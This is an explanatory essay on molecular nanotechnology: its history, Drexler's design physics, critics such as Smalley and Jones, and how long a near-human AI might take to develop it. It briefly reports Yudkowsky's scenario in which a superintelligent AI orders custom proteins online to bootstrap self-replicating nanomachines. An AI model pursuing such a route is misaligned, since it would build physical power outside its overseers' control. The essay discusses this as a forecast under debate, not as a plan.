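# How long a near-human AI would take to develop molecular nanotechnology, and what nanotechnology shows about the distance to the physical limits of technology

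## The question and the terms it depends on

Molecular nanotechnology, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed way of making things in which machines guide molecules to chosen positions, so that the product's atoms end up where the designer wanted them. In its most ambitious versions, the machines also copy themselves, and a desktop factory turns cheap chemicals into finished goods. Nobody has built such a factory. The question is how long a near-human AI would need to develop one. A near-human AI is about as able as a skilled human researcher, but may run faster than a person and in many copies.

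The second question is how far present technology is from the limits set by physics. Molecular nanotechnology is a standard example of something that known physics appears to permit but nobody can yet make. If it works as its proponents calculate, present technology is far from those limits, and the time an AI would need to develop nanotechnology is one measure of how fast that distance could shrink.

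### From Feynman's lecture to the nanofactory

Histories of the idea usually start with a lecture that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society on 29 December 1959. In *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom*, Feynman (1960) first explained that the Encyclopaedia Britannica, shrunk 25,000 times, would fit on the head of a pin, with about 1,000 atoms still under each printed dot. He then proposed making small machines in stages. An operator would use mechanical hands at one quarter of normal size to make tools and hands at one sixteenth, and repeat the process at smaller scales, making ten copies of the hands at each stage. A billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would need less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe. Feynman called this "a very long and very difficult program", since the tools must gain precision at every stage and very small parts stick to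 one another.

He asked only near the end whether people could one day arrange individual atoms. He saw nothing in the principles of physics that ruled it out, provided the arrangement was chemically stable. He also suspected that by then chemists would have learned to synthesize anything by their own methods, which would make the physicists' machines useless for chemical synthesis.

In *Molecular Engineering* (1981), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that once people could design proteins, they could use them to build molecular machinery that could position reactive groups of atoms with atomic precision. This route doesn't require making a long series of smaller and smaller lathes, because its first tools are already molecules.

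The basic operation is mechanosynthesis, making chemical bonds by mechanically positioning reactive molecules, whereas in ordinary solution chemistry the molecules meet at random. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in their survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, trace the concept to a 1981 paper by Drexler. Drexler argued there that heat shakes a typical molecular structure by only a modest fraction of the distance between atoms, so a molecular tool can still reach the right spot.

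An assembler is a programmable molecular machine that builds structures by mechanosynthesis. Drexler popularized the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The book's first chapter, reproduced in *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2023), opens with coal and diamonds, which differ in how their atoms are arranged. In a passage reprinted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler pictured the assembler as a box with a stubby arm a hundred atoms long. A device behind the box reads instructions from a tape, conveyors bring in molecules, and the arm adds them to an unfinished structure, changing the tool at its tip as needed.

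Cells already contain a molecular machine similar to an assembler. The ribosome makes proteins by adding amino acids one after another in the order that a genetic message specifies. Freitas and Merkle make this comparison but note that a ribosome forms only one kind of bond, whereas an assembler with changeable tips could form several.

Drexler wrote in 1986 that assemblers would not be able to build everything that could exist. Some readers have still taken "assembler" to mean a machine that can make anything at all. This is somewhat understandable, because Drexler also used the broader phrase "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist", which the American charity evaluator GiveWell quotes in its 2015 overview, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*.

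A nanofactory is a system of many such devices that makes large products, possibly including another nanofactory. Drexler analysed nanofactories in his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992). GiveWell uses "molecular nanotechnology" for the 1986 idea of small mobile assemblers and "atomically precise manufacturing" for the factory. It reports that Drexler considers his analysis of the factory firmer than his analysis of the assemblers. People arguing about AI mostly ignore this distinction.

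Another recurring word, "diamondoid", reflects the need for stiffness. Thermal motion constantly jostles an arm this small, so the arm must be extremely stiff to hold its position. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* gives this as the reason for the interest in diamond, the stiffest material around. Strictly, diamondoids are a family of cage-shaped hydrocarbons, but writers on nanotechnology often use the word for any very stiff, strongly bonded solid, and some writers on AI use it even more loosely. The critical essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* takes its title from a scenario by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI's nanomachinery builds "diamondoid bacteria" that replicate on solar power.

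The word "nanotechnology" has moved furthest from its original meaning. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research programme, defines it as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Carbon nanotubes and DNA folded into shapes both fall under that definition. The programme received more than $1.5 billion in the 2015 federal budget, but GiveWell found no focused effort toward atomically precise manufacturing in it. Spending on nanotechnology is therefore a poor guide to progress on what Drexler described. "Assembler" is also used more loosely now. *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* (2020) gives Drexler's definition but still uses the word for the polymer-making system it reports.

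### Five endpoints

Estimates of the time to molecular nanotechnology differ partly because people use at least five different endpoints. GiveWell interviewed specialists whose timelines seemed to conflict, but could not tell how much they really disagreed, because the term has no precise definition and different parts of the technology could arrive at different times.

| Endpoint | What counts as reaching it | What remains to do |
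|---|---|---|
| Checked design | A complete description of a machine that survives calculation and simulation | Build any part of it |
| One controlled placement | An instrument puts an atom or molecule at a chosen site, and it stays there | Repeat it quickly, reliably and in three dimensions |
| Programmable assembler | A molecular machine makes different structures from different instructions | Make the machine's own parts |
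| Self-copying nanofactory | A factory makes a complete second factory from simple chemicals | Multiply, and design goods worth making |
| Mass output | Many factories produce useful goods in bulk | Nothing that the term requires |

A checked design needs no laboratory, so an AI that could only think and run simulations might produce one. IBM researchers have already achieved controlled placement. They spelled out the company's name on a flat surface with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which can move single atoms with a very sharp tip. Those letters are a long way from a manufactured object, but the work would already be finished if controlled placement were the endpoint.

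Programmability is a stricter test than precision, because a molecule can repeat one motion perfectly without being programmable. *Site-to-site peptide transport on a molecular platform using a small-molecule robotic arm* identifies the key feature of a factory robot as its ability to deliver different outcomes in response to different commands. The ribosome has this ability, but the stiff machines that Drexler had in mind have not reached this point. According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, decades of effort have brought little success in producing working examples of them.

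Self-copying comes in degrees. Yudkowsky's *Total Nano Domination* (2008) describes machines that make 25, 50, 90 or 99 percent of themselves and still need one expensive computer chip from outside. Copying from purified feedstock is also easier than copying from whatever lies in the environment. A commenter on the essay added that a machine might copy itself slowly, or only at a controlled temperature and humidity, and thought the first true self-copiers would very likely need those controlled conditions. Two people who agree on every technical fact could therefore give different years for "self-replication" because they define it differently.

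The step from a self-copying factory to mass output could be short or long. If factories double in number within hours, as Drexler's calculations allow, quantity soon stops being the obstacle, but designing useful products may remain one. Yudkowsky compared this with computing, where programmers control every bit and still need an immense amount of engineering to make the bits do anything useful. A group with the first self-copying machines would have no tested product designs to build unless someone had developed and tested them beforehand.

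### The 2008 debate

The question about AI took its present shape in a late 2008 online debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). On 1 December, Yudkowsky wrote that he expected an AI at some point to improve within weeks or hours until it was far more intelligent than anything else. He expected it then to quickly produce advances that would take humans decades, "probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology". He suggested that it might begin by ordering custom proteins over the internet, with a 72-hour turnaround.

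Hanson thought it implausible that a single AI could go from unimportant to world-dominating in about a week. By his estimate, its capability would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude in that time, far faster than most growth economists or AI researchers would estimate. Yudkowsky replied that the figure did not sound right and gave a rough sequence of his own, in which an AI would take some number of years to reach a critical point, improve by between a hundredfold and a millionfold before developing nanotechnology, and grow further after that.

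Yudkowsky expects nanotechnology to come after the AI has far surpassed human ability, so his prediction does not give a time for an AI that merely matches a good researcher. Hanson's picture is closer to the near-human case. Yudkowsky described it, with some impatience, as a world of minds much like human ones, only cheaper and more numerous. Hanson expected the economy in such a world to double every week to month, but he doubted that a small group could get far ahead of everyone else with a few ideas. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and early hypertext to make better tools for making tools, but who never came close to displacing an industry. Hanson also thought that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

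### Four things to fix about the AI

Much of that disagreement arose because the two men had different kinds of AI in mind. Near-human AI has at least four properties that can vary separately.

The most obvious ambiguity in "human-level" is about ability. People use the term both for an AI that can replace an ordinary remote worker and for one that matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which is a stronger assumption.

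Thinking faster and running more copies are easy to confuse because both add researcher-years. Yudkowsky objected that ten thousand researchers working for one year cannot do what a hundred researchers do in a hundred years, though the total labour is the same. Hanson replied that research employers such as Intel willingly trade a worker's hours against salary and experience, so a model that counts only speed omits a lot. Who is right about nanotechnology depends on its serial time, the time taken by steps that must follow one another. Extra copies cannot shorten serial time, and faster thinking can shorten it only where the steps consist of thinking.

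The last property is access to laboratories and robots. One reader of *Total Nano Domination* asked how much research time goes to thinking and how much to physical experiments, and whether faster minds would get results from the Large Hadron Collider sooner. In Yudkowsky's own example, each batch of proteins takes 72 hours, so an AI that must see one result before placing the next order gets about 120 rounds a year, however fast it thinks. More copies of the AI could test many proteins in each round, which might reduce the number of rounds needed, but they would not shorten each round.

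How long a near-human AI would take to develop molecular nanotechnology depends on how many copies run, how fast they run, what laboratory they have, and what endpoint is meant. A million copies running at a hundred times human speed without a laboratory might produce a checked design quickly but never place an atom. A single copy of an equally able AI, running at human speed with the best-equipped laboratory in the world, would add roughly one good scientist to the field.

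### Epoch AI's proposal

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), published on 7 July by a research group that studies trends in AI, sets out a procedure for making the question answerable. It responds to claims such as that of the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a vast population of superhuman AIs to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI splits such claims in half. It finds it plausible that AIs would improve very quickly once they had automated AI research. The other half, that enough capable AIs could then build these technologies in a couple of years, depends on how hard each technology is, and people rarely work that out. The proposal has three steps:

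1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. State assumptions about the AI, such as its ability, its speed, the number of workers and the physical equipment they control.
3. Estimate how long that AI would take, or what resources it would need.

Epoch AI could think of only one person who had done this publicly, though there may be others its staff didn't know of. Damon Binder designed a minimal solar power system for an economy with abundant robot labour, and found that it could double in size in a matter of weeks. Related work falls short of this. Growth models predict economic output, which may be a bad proxy for when any particular machine will arrive. Exploratory engineering, which uses established physics to analyse devices that nobody can yet build, has produced detailed designs for nanotechnology but seldom covers who would build them.

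The near-human case is useful even to someone who expects AI to go far beyond that level. Epoch AI reasons that if a billion AIs at the level of top experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. A finding that expert-level AIs would fail would not settle whether more capable ones could succeed, but it would show which further abilities the dispute depends on.

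Epoch AI defends exploratory engineering against the claim that it never works by citing cases where it did. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Arthur C. Clarke described communication satellites in fixed positions above the equator about 19 years before they existed. Epoch AI concedes that it picked these examples to make its point, and that the record might look worse if all the failed attempts were visible. The examples also support the first step of the procedure better than the third, because Tsiolkovsky was right about the physics but could not have used his equation to predict when a rocket would reach space.

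## Design calculations: would molecular machines work?

Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) is the main attempt to calculate whether molecular machines would work, as Tsiolkovsky did for rockets. It grew out of Drexler's 1991 MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation*, which the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky supervised. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* calls the thesis an impressive first pass, given the computers of 1991, but reports that most scientists have been extremely sceptical of the assembler designs. The forum post *Drexler's Nanosystems is now available online* describes the book as "mostly valid physics", though its author is still unsure.

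The core of the argument is about how fast small machines can move, how much heat shakes them, how often they make mistakes, and how their tiny products could add up to something large. None of this needs advanced mathematics.

### Why smaller machines work faster

Suppose every part of a machine shrinks to a tenth of its length, while the stress in the material stays the same. Force is proportional to a part's cross-sectional area, so it falls a hundredfold, while mass is proportional to volume and falls a thousandfold. The parts can then accelerate ten times as fast. They reach the same top speed but have a tenth as far to travel, so each cycle takes a tenth of the time. Freitas and Merkle apply this reasoning to assemblers and conclude that assembly time should fall roughly in proportion to the machine's size.

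By this rule, an arm one metre long that makes one movement per second would make ten million per second if it were 100 nanometres long. Drexler's figure for mechanosynthesis is about a million operations per second for each device, so it does not require the full speedup.

Small size also has drawbacks. In the example above, power falls a hundredfold while volume falls a thousandfold, so each cubic centimetre of machinery handles ten times the power and must shed more heat. Wear is also worse, because a thin part has less material to lose. Jacob Rintamaki notes in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (2024) that Drexler treats bearings as a special concern for this reason. Rintamaki, a Stanford student, went through the book's early chapters claim by claim while preparing his own experiments.

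### How heat shakes a tool tip

A tool on the end of a molecular arm behaves much like a weight on a spring. Heat keeps it moving, with an average energy of ½kT in each direction, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. Pushing the tip a distance x off target takes an energy of ½kₛx², where kₛ is the stiffness of the arm. Setting the average of the second quantity equal to the first gives the positional uncertainty:

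σ = √(kT / kₛ)

Freitas and Merkle use this formula from *Nanosystems* to check whether an assembler's outer wall is steady enough to support its arm.

At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. For an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is about 0.02 nanometres. Drexler gives a tolerance of about 0.1 nanometres for positioning reactive molecules, so the typical error is about a fifth of the tolerance. A stiffness of 10 N/m is modest by molecular standards, since the stretching stiffness of a single carbon–carbon bond is about 440 N/m.

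Rare, large errors also matter, because a machine that performs a million operations a second will encounter them. If the arm is equally stiff in both sideways directions, the probability that the tip is more than a distance r from its target is exp(−kₛr²/2kT). The table applies this formula to an allowed error of 0.1 nanometres at 300 K.

| Stiffness (N/m) | Positional uncertainty (nm) | Chance of being more than 0.1 nm off |
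|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 | 3 in 10 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 6 in a million |
| 20 | 0.014 | 3 in 100 billion |
| 30 | 0.012 | 2 in 10¹⁶ |

At a stiffness of 10 N/m and a million operations a second, the tip would be out of place several times every second, but at 30 N/m this would happen less than once a century. Small changes in stiffness therefore have enormous effects on reliability, and a machine made of folded proteins would be much less stiff than a diamond-like one. GiveWell reports that Drexler himself expects an early positioning device made of biological molecules to be accurate only to about a nanometre, which is too coarse to guide small molecules.

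The example does not account for the combined flexibility of a real arm, the tool it holds and the workpiece. Two parts of 20 N/m joined end to end have a combined stiffness of only 10 N/m. The formula also ignores quantum uncertainty, but Drexler calculates that heat has a larger effect at room temperature in stiff parts larger than about a nanometre, and Rintamaki agrees. More seriously, the example does not show whether the molecule will react when it arrives, whether it will detach from the tool, how much friction the arm must overcome, or how anyone would build the arm.

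### From reaction barriers to error rates

Molecules react by crossing an energy barrier, and the rate falls exponentially as the barrier rises. If an unwanted reaction has a barrier higher than the wanted one by ΔE, it happens roughly exp(−ΔE/kT) times as often. Every additional 2.3 kT reduces errors tenfold, so an error rate of one in 10¹⁵ requires a gap of about 35 kT, around a quarter of the energy needed to break a carbon–carbon bond.

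In a flask, the molecules have to supply this gap, but in mechanosynthesis the arm can supply some of it, because the molecule can reach a wrong site only if the arm bends. Bending an arm with a stiffness of 10 N/m by one carbon–carbon bond length (0.154 nanometres) takes about 29 kT of energy, which alone would keep such mistakes to about 4 in 10¹³. Stiffness offers less protection when the molecule reaches the right site but reacts in the wrong way, for example by attaching in the wrong orientation or rearranging the surface beneath it. Designers have to examine those possibilities one reaction at a time.

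The larger the product, the lower the error rate must be. Freitas and Merkle quote a popular account from 1991 in which Drexler gave a rate of one in a trillion. The later book contains a stricter figure and a looser one. Freitas and Merkle report that mature systems would aim for one error in 10¹⁵ operations, while a "minimal" assembler with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms could tolerate one in 100 million. If each atom took one operation, the minimal assembler would make an average of 0.2 mistakes while copying itself, and about four in five copies would have none. At one mistake per million operations, the average copy would contain 20 mistakes.

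Large products cannot be perfect even at the better error rates. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so one error in a trillion would leave some 50 trillion atoms out of place. These errors may not matter in a structural beam, but machinery needs spare parts and a design that keeps working when some parts fail. Drexler builds in redundancy, but Rintamaki thinks he relies too much on the assumption that faults appear quickly and are easy to detect. Detecting slow damage, such as that from radiation, may need internal sensors and long periods of testing.

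### How small parts become large products

One arm working alone would be too slow to make anything visible. Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) estimates that a single device placing a million atoms per second would take more than a billion years to make a gram.

Making a kilogram in an hour would take about 10¹⁶ such devices, if each operation placed one carbon atom. The arm that Drexler designed has about 4 million atoms, so 10¹⁶ of them would weigh only about a gram. Such an arm could handle as many atoms as it contains in about four seconds, which is the basic reason the calculations predict fast self-copying. Most of the weight and time in a real factory would go to other tasks, such as supplying molecules, delivering power and instructions, removing heat, and moving finished pieces out of the way.

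Drexler joins the pieces by convergent assembly, in which small machines make small blocks, larger machines join these into larger blocks, and so on. If each object consists of a thousand pieces from the previous stage, ten stages are enough to get from molecules to a car, since 1,000¹⁰ is 10³⁰ and a car contains roughly 10²⁸ atoms.

The larger machines are slower, but they do not create a bottleneck. If two layers of machines cover the same area and the machines in one are ten times longer, that layer has a hundredth as many machines, and each works a tenth as fast. But each block they handle is a thousand times heavier, so both layers pass the same mass per hour.

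Freitas and Merkle describe how Drexler's factory would go about this:

1. Small organic molecules enter in solution, and the factory sorts them and turns them to face the right way.
2. Mills, which are conveyor systems that repeat one fixed operation, build them into blocks between a tenth of a micrometre and one micrometre across.
3. Programmable arms join these blocks into larger and larger parts.

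The system has ten stages, weighs about a kilogram, and produces a one-kilogram object about 20 centimetres across in roughly an hour. If it can make every part it contains, it can also copy itself in about an hour. At the front of the book, Drexler gives a more cautious figure of under 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) for doubling a stock of production equipment.

Running this factory would release about 1.1 kilowatts of heat, comparable to a small electric heater. The hydrogen-rich feedstock is also the fuel, because the factory in effect burns the hydrogen with oxygen and keeps the carbon. Freitas's *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999) gives Drexler's energy budget for making the diamond-like parts. Each kilogram releases 17 megajoules, of which about 15 are available to do work. The machinery turns about 3 megajoules into heat, leaving a surplus of 12. Joining the small parts into bigger structures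 uses energy, so the surplus for a finished product would be smaller.

These figures are consistent with one another, but they describe a general architecture more than a specific machine. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* says that earlier proposals, including Drexler's, had too little detail to estimate their practical difficulty. Rintamaki leaves the claim about a kilogram of product undecided because nobody has come close to convergent assembly. If the copying time is wrong, he expects the cause to be many small, compounding inefficiencies in motors, gearboxes and sensors.

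### Smalley's fingers

The best-known criticism of this picture came from Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecule buckminsterfullerene. In a September 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he made two objections that are still cited by nickname. "Fat fingers" is the claim that controlling a reaction would take manipulators for about ten atoms, which would not all fit in so small a space. "Sticky fingers" is the claim that an atom would bond to the manipulator and could not be released.

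Drexler answered that he had never proposed a hand with ten fingers. A tool needs perhaps three atoms at its working end, and the rest of the machine can sit farther back. On stickiness, he cited experiments in which researchers had picked up and released individual atoms. Rintamaki, who is sympathetic to Drexler, thinks these replies won the argument. The reply to "fat fingers" is convincing, because Smalley was criticizing a machine that Drexler hadn't proposed. The reply to "sticky fingers" is weaker, because it shows only that some atoms can be released on some surfaces, whereas a factory would need release to work for every tool it uses.

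Smalley made a better argument later, in a 2003 exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*. He wrote that making atoms react as intended requires a large, complicated group of surrounding atoms, "something very much like an enzyme". Enzymes work in water, which would rule out most of the materials Drexler wanted to make. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes, and that conveyors and positioning devices would bring the molecules together instead of solvents and random motion. The physicist Mark Gubrud, whom Freitas and Merkle quote, did liken an assembler to an enzyme.

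The disagreement is about how much of an enzyme's complexity is necessary. An enzyme has to find its target molecule in a crowded liquid, hold it in the right position and help it over the reaction's energy barrier. A machine that already holds the molecule doesn't need to find it, and the machine's stiffness keeps the molecule in position. Whether pushing from one direction is enough to get the molecule over the barrier depends on the reaction. None of the people GiveWell interviewed described the exchange as conclusive.

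### Objections from chemistry

One critic, writing on an online forum about "nanobots" that might outcompete living cells, developed Smalley's line of thought in much more detail. The critic argued mainly that useful chemistry needs flexible molecules. An enzyme changes shape to grip its target, and also to use the energy of a favourable reaction to drive an unfavourable one. A rigid tool can do neither, and it cannot detect whether a reaction has happened. But heat shakes a flexible tool so violently that precise positioning becomes pointless. The critic concluded that a nanobot would need enzymes anyway, so there would be little reason to build one instead of using a cell.

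Parts of this objection have answers. Freitas and Merkle describe assemblers that would supply the missing energy through mechanical force, which would do one of the jobs that shape changes do in enzymes. *Nanosystems* has a section on devices that measure force, shape and position, and on repeating a measurement to make it more reliable. But nobody has built these devices, and the critic is right that protein-sized position sensors do not exist.

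Building diamond also requires a very good vacuum, because the reactive carbon fragments involved would attack water, air and almost any enzyme. The critic argues that a microscopic machine could not maintain one, because gas would leak in whenever material passed through the wall and pumps would use too much energy, and that parts without liquid around them would clump together. Commenters replied that this assumes the machine must live like a bacterium and carry its energy in molecules. Electricity or a moving shaft can bring power through a sealed wall. In Drexler's factory, bearings hold the moving parts in place, so they do not drift into one another. A desktop factory, unlike a bacterium-sized replicator, could also use large, ordinary vacuum pumps.

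The critic also asks how a free-living nanobot with a diamond shell could open up and divide, since there is no known way to remove carbon atoms from diamond at low temperature. Drexler's minimal assembler may avoid this problem because it would build bricks in a sealed internal workspace and push them out, as Freitas and Merkle describe. Separating a finished diamond part from the machine that grew it is still a design problem, because the part needs handles that hold it firmly during the work and then release it.

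Most of these objections apply more strongly to small replicators living in the open than to an enclosed factory. One commenter suggested that biology might remain the fastest way to replicate, while dry machinery made valuable things that cells cannot, such as better computers. The calculations for a nanofactory lend little support to Yudkowsky's AI scenario, which requires machines that survive and reproduce outdoors on sunlight and air.

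The physicist Richard Jones, author of *Soft Machines*, has raised similar doubts about friction, jamming and the stability of diamond surfaces. Supporters of the diamond route respond in the Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*. They propose sealed housings to keep biological debris out of the gears, and surface coatings to stop most small diamond crystals from turning into graphite. They rely on superlubricity to limit friction, citing the very low friction that researchers have measured between certain surfaces whose atoms do not line up. They grant that Jones's technical challenges are real, and say they had known about these and many others for years.

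### What an independent review confirms and disputes

Rintamaki's review covers the first five of the book's sixteen chapters, which contain most of the underlying physics. He accepts the mathematics of positional uncertainty and the treatment of stiff molecular parts as springs. He considers a million operations per second reasonable, since some microscope probes already vibrate hundreds of millions of times a second. A reader of his draft pointed out that those vibrations are up and down, and sideways movement is usually much slower.

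Rintamaki's main disagreement with Drexler is about friction. Later studies of Drexler's mechanical computers, which use sliding rods instead of electrical signals, found more ways to lose energy than his book had included. Rintamaki expects other sliding parts to have similar problems. He thinks positional uncertainty "isn't the big problem". He also dislikes Drexler's use of continuum models, which treat a solid as a smooth substance rather than as individual atoms. Such models work well when a part is much larger than an atom, but two surfaces sliding over each other deform in ways that depend on the position of each atom.

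Rintamaki finds one of Drexler's main figures unbelievable at large scale: the calculation that small electric motors could convert 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre. At that density, less than 200 cubic metres of motors would handle as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The calculation neglects electrical resistance and friction, and although the figure might hold for one tiny motor, it is a poor guide to what a room full of them could do. Rintamaki also doubts the book's figure for tensile strength, but this objection seems to rest on a mistake in the units. He gives the figure as 5 × 10¹⁰ gigapascals, whereas the list that GiveWell reproduces has 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals, a billion times less.

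Rintamaki expects AI to improve models of molecules but thinks that an AI would still need a great deal of experimental feedback, because molecules are hard to simulate accurately. Describing one particle in three dimensions with ten points along each axis takes 1,000 points. Describing 300 atoms the same way takes 10⁹⁰⁰ points, more than any computer could store. Chemists therefore use approximations, and the faster ones are usually less accurate. The fastest methods treat bonds as springs and cannot describe bonds that break or form, as bonds do at the tip of an assembler. Rintamaki concludes that simulations are better for ruling designs out than for proving that they work.

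Drexler's partial defence is that a designer, unlike a scientist studying nature, can choose which molecules to work with. Stiff structures with high energy barriers around them behave predictably even when the model is somewhat wrong, and Rintamaki finds this argument sensible. He also considers Drexler's comparison with transistors mostly valid. Most arrangements of silicon make terrible switches, and engineers don't use those. A near-human AI could therefore make good progress on a checked design by staying with structures that existing methods handle well. It would have much more trouble with friction, where the models are weak and there are few measurements to correct them.

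### The National Research Council's verdict

The US Congress asked for an assessment of molecular self-assembly as a way of manufacturing, and the committee responsible also chose to consider Drexler's more ambitious proposal. Its findings appear in *Molecular Self-Assembly*, a chapter of the National Research Council's report *A Matter of Size* (2006).

The committee had no doubt that self-assembly, in which molecules come together on their own, can make materials and simple devices, but it explained why this would not be enough for very complex products. Simple self-assembly can't correct errors, and the chance of a serious mistake grows with the number of parts, so at some level of complexity almost every product has one. Cells and factories deal with this by sorting, purifying and restricting how parts can move. The committee's reasoning here is close to Drexler's.

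The committee was much less sure about machines that direct each reaction. It accepted that Drexler's arguments use established science and did not identify a specific error in them. But it found the proposal hard to evaluate because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. To make large objects, the machinery would have to work very fast, with very few errors and almost perfect energy efficiency. The committee concluded that the range of reactions, error rates, speed and efficiency that such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It said that researchers could calculate in theory how perfect and complex the products might be, but could not predict this with confidence.

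The committee neither called the idea impossible nor endorsed Drexler's numbers, though people on both sides have quoted its conclusions as a victory. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations connected to the theoretical models. It also roughly projected that if the smallest features in mass-produced chips kept halving about every five years, industry would reach atomic scale in about 40 years. That projection concerns patterning surfaces, and the committee warned that the actual course would depend on factors nobody could predict.

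A report by Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and found no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. GiveWell found that the relevant pages drew on only a few sources, including the Smalley exchange, and seemed to address the small mobile assemblers of 1986 more than the factory. The specialists GiveWell interviewed generally thought some form of atomically precise manufacturing was possible in principle, but they had doubts about particular parts of it. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at Nottingham, expected it to work with only a limited range of materials, and Jones doubted that soft, protein-like machines could lead to hard, diamond-like ones.

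### What exploratory engineering can establish

Exploratory engineering can show that a design breaks no known physical law. One workable design is enough, so the designer can choose convenient materials, leave wide safety margins and avoid poorly understood effects. Drexler seldom looks for the best device, and he would rather reject a design that works than accept one that doesn't. If his calculations are right, they give a lower bound on what technology could eventually do.

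The calculations strongly support the claim that a stiff arm can hold its tip steady at room temperature, because the physics is simple and a skeptic can check it in a few lines. The case for a complete factory that copies itself in an hour is much weaker, because it depends on thousands of kinds of parts working together and on friction staying low in all of them. An error in one place could make the factory ten times slower without making it impossible.

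The National Research Council observed that showing a structure would be stable does not show how to make it, and that making these structures might be easy "but only by using tools that do not yet exist". The obvious tool for building a diamond-like arm is another diamond-like arm. *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, written by supporters of the idea, acknowledges that a great many technical challenges stand in the way of even demonstrating feasibility.

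In the last chapter of *Nanosystems*, Drexler plans backwards from the finished factory. He asks what simpler machine could build it, and repeats the question until he reaches something that chemists might make with existing methods. The resulting sequence starts with blocks that assemble themselves in liquid, continues with crude machines that work in solution, and ends with sealed machines that handle diamond-like materials. An AI could examine thousands of such sequences and discard those with an impossible step. To estimate how long a remaining sequence would take, it would also need laboratory data on how many attempts fail at each step before one succeeds.

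## How far present technology is from the physical limits, and what nanotechnology marks

People who bring molecular nanotechnology into arguments about AI often want to make a point about technology in general. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, for example, write in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* that the point of their analysis is "to argue that human technology is far from the limits of possibility". The piece is an online supplement to their 2025 book on superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

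### The marker argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Known physics permits molecular nanotechnology.
2. Present manufacturing is far below it.
3. The gap between present technology and the permitted maximum is therefore at least as large as the gap between present manufacturing and molecular nanotechnology.
4. The time an AI needs to develop nanotechnology therefore indicates how fast intelligence can cross that gap.

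The third step follows from the first two, and it gives only a minimum for the gap between present technology and the physical limits. If physics permits something better than nanotechnology, the gap is larger. Drexler's cautious designs are probably not the best of their kind. *Nanosystems* used sliding-rod computers because they were easier to analyze than electronic ones. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Drexler and Ralph Merkle tried a more ambitious design four years later and calculated that it would produce 10,000 times less heat per operation, though with less cautious assumptions.

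The first step depends on calculations that are good for a single stiff arm but much weaker for a factory that copies itself in an hour. Even if assemblers can never work, though, much of the gap between present technology and the physical limits remains. Computer chips use far more energy than the physical minimum, and memory cards hold far less data than DNA does in the same volume.

The fourth step is the weakest, but forecasts about AI depend on it, because the first three could all be true of a technology that takes a thousand years to develop.

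Yudkowsky (2013) stops at nanotechnology for a separate reason. In his scenario in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ*, an AI orders custom proteins and mixes them into an artificial ribosome controlled by sound. It then builds several further generations of machinery, ending with diamond-like nanotechnology. He doesn't describe what comes next, because from a human point of view anything more advanced is "just overkill". This claim is more about people than physics, because further inventions would make little difference to anyone trying to compete with an AI that could already rearrange matter however it liked. He clearly doesn't think technology ends there, since he goes on to discuss taking Jupiter apart to build a shell of solar collectors around the Sun.

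### Technological maturity and the completion conjecture

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines "technological maturity" as a state in which a civilisation's capabilities are close to the maximum it could feasibly achieve. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he proposes the technological completion conjecture: if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively cease, it will eventually deliver every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

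He reasons that neglected technologies become easier to develop. Better instruments and understanding in other fields may open an indirect route, or make the direct route so easy that even a tiny effort succeeds. Funding decisions can therefore speed up or delay a capability, but not prevent it.

Bostrom points out that the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would produce it, or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so. Research could also stop before the work is complete, in which case the conjecture would not apply.

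Nanotechnology could plausibly be the first exception, because every route from existing chemistry to the first diamond-like arm might contain a step that never works. Nobody has found such a barrier or completed a route.

The conjecture is also about capabilities, not particular devices. A civilisation that made cheap, strong, precise goods with engineered cells, or by some method nobody has thought of, would have the capability without building a nanofactory. So someone can fully accept the conjecture and still doubt that Drexler's machines will exist.

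Technology may not have a single end point. Vinding, in *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, considers "end-state technologies" that nobody could improve further, in areas such as computing power, data storage, speed of travel, materials and precision manufacturing. He notes that there may be significant trade-offs between them. For example, a computer that uses the least possible energy would probably not be the fastest. Measuring how far present technology is from the limits therefore means measuring each kind of performance separately.

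### How large the gap is

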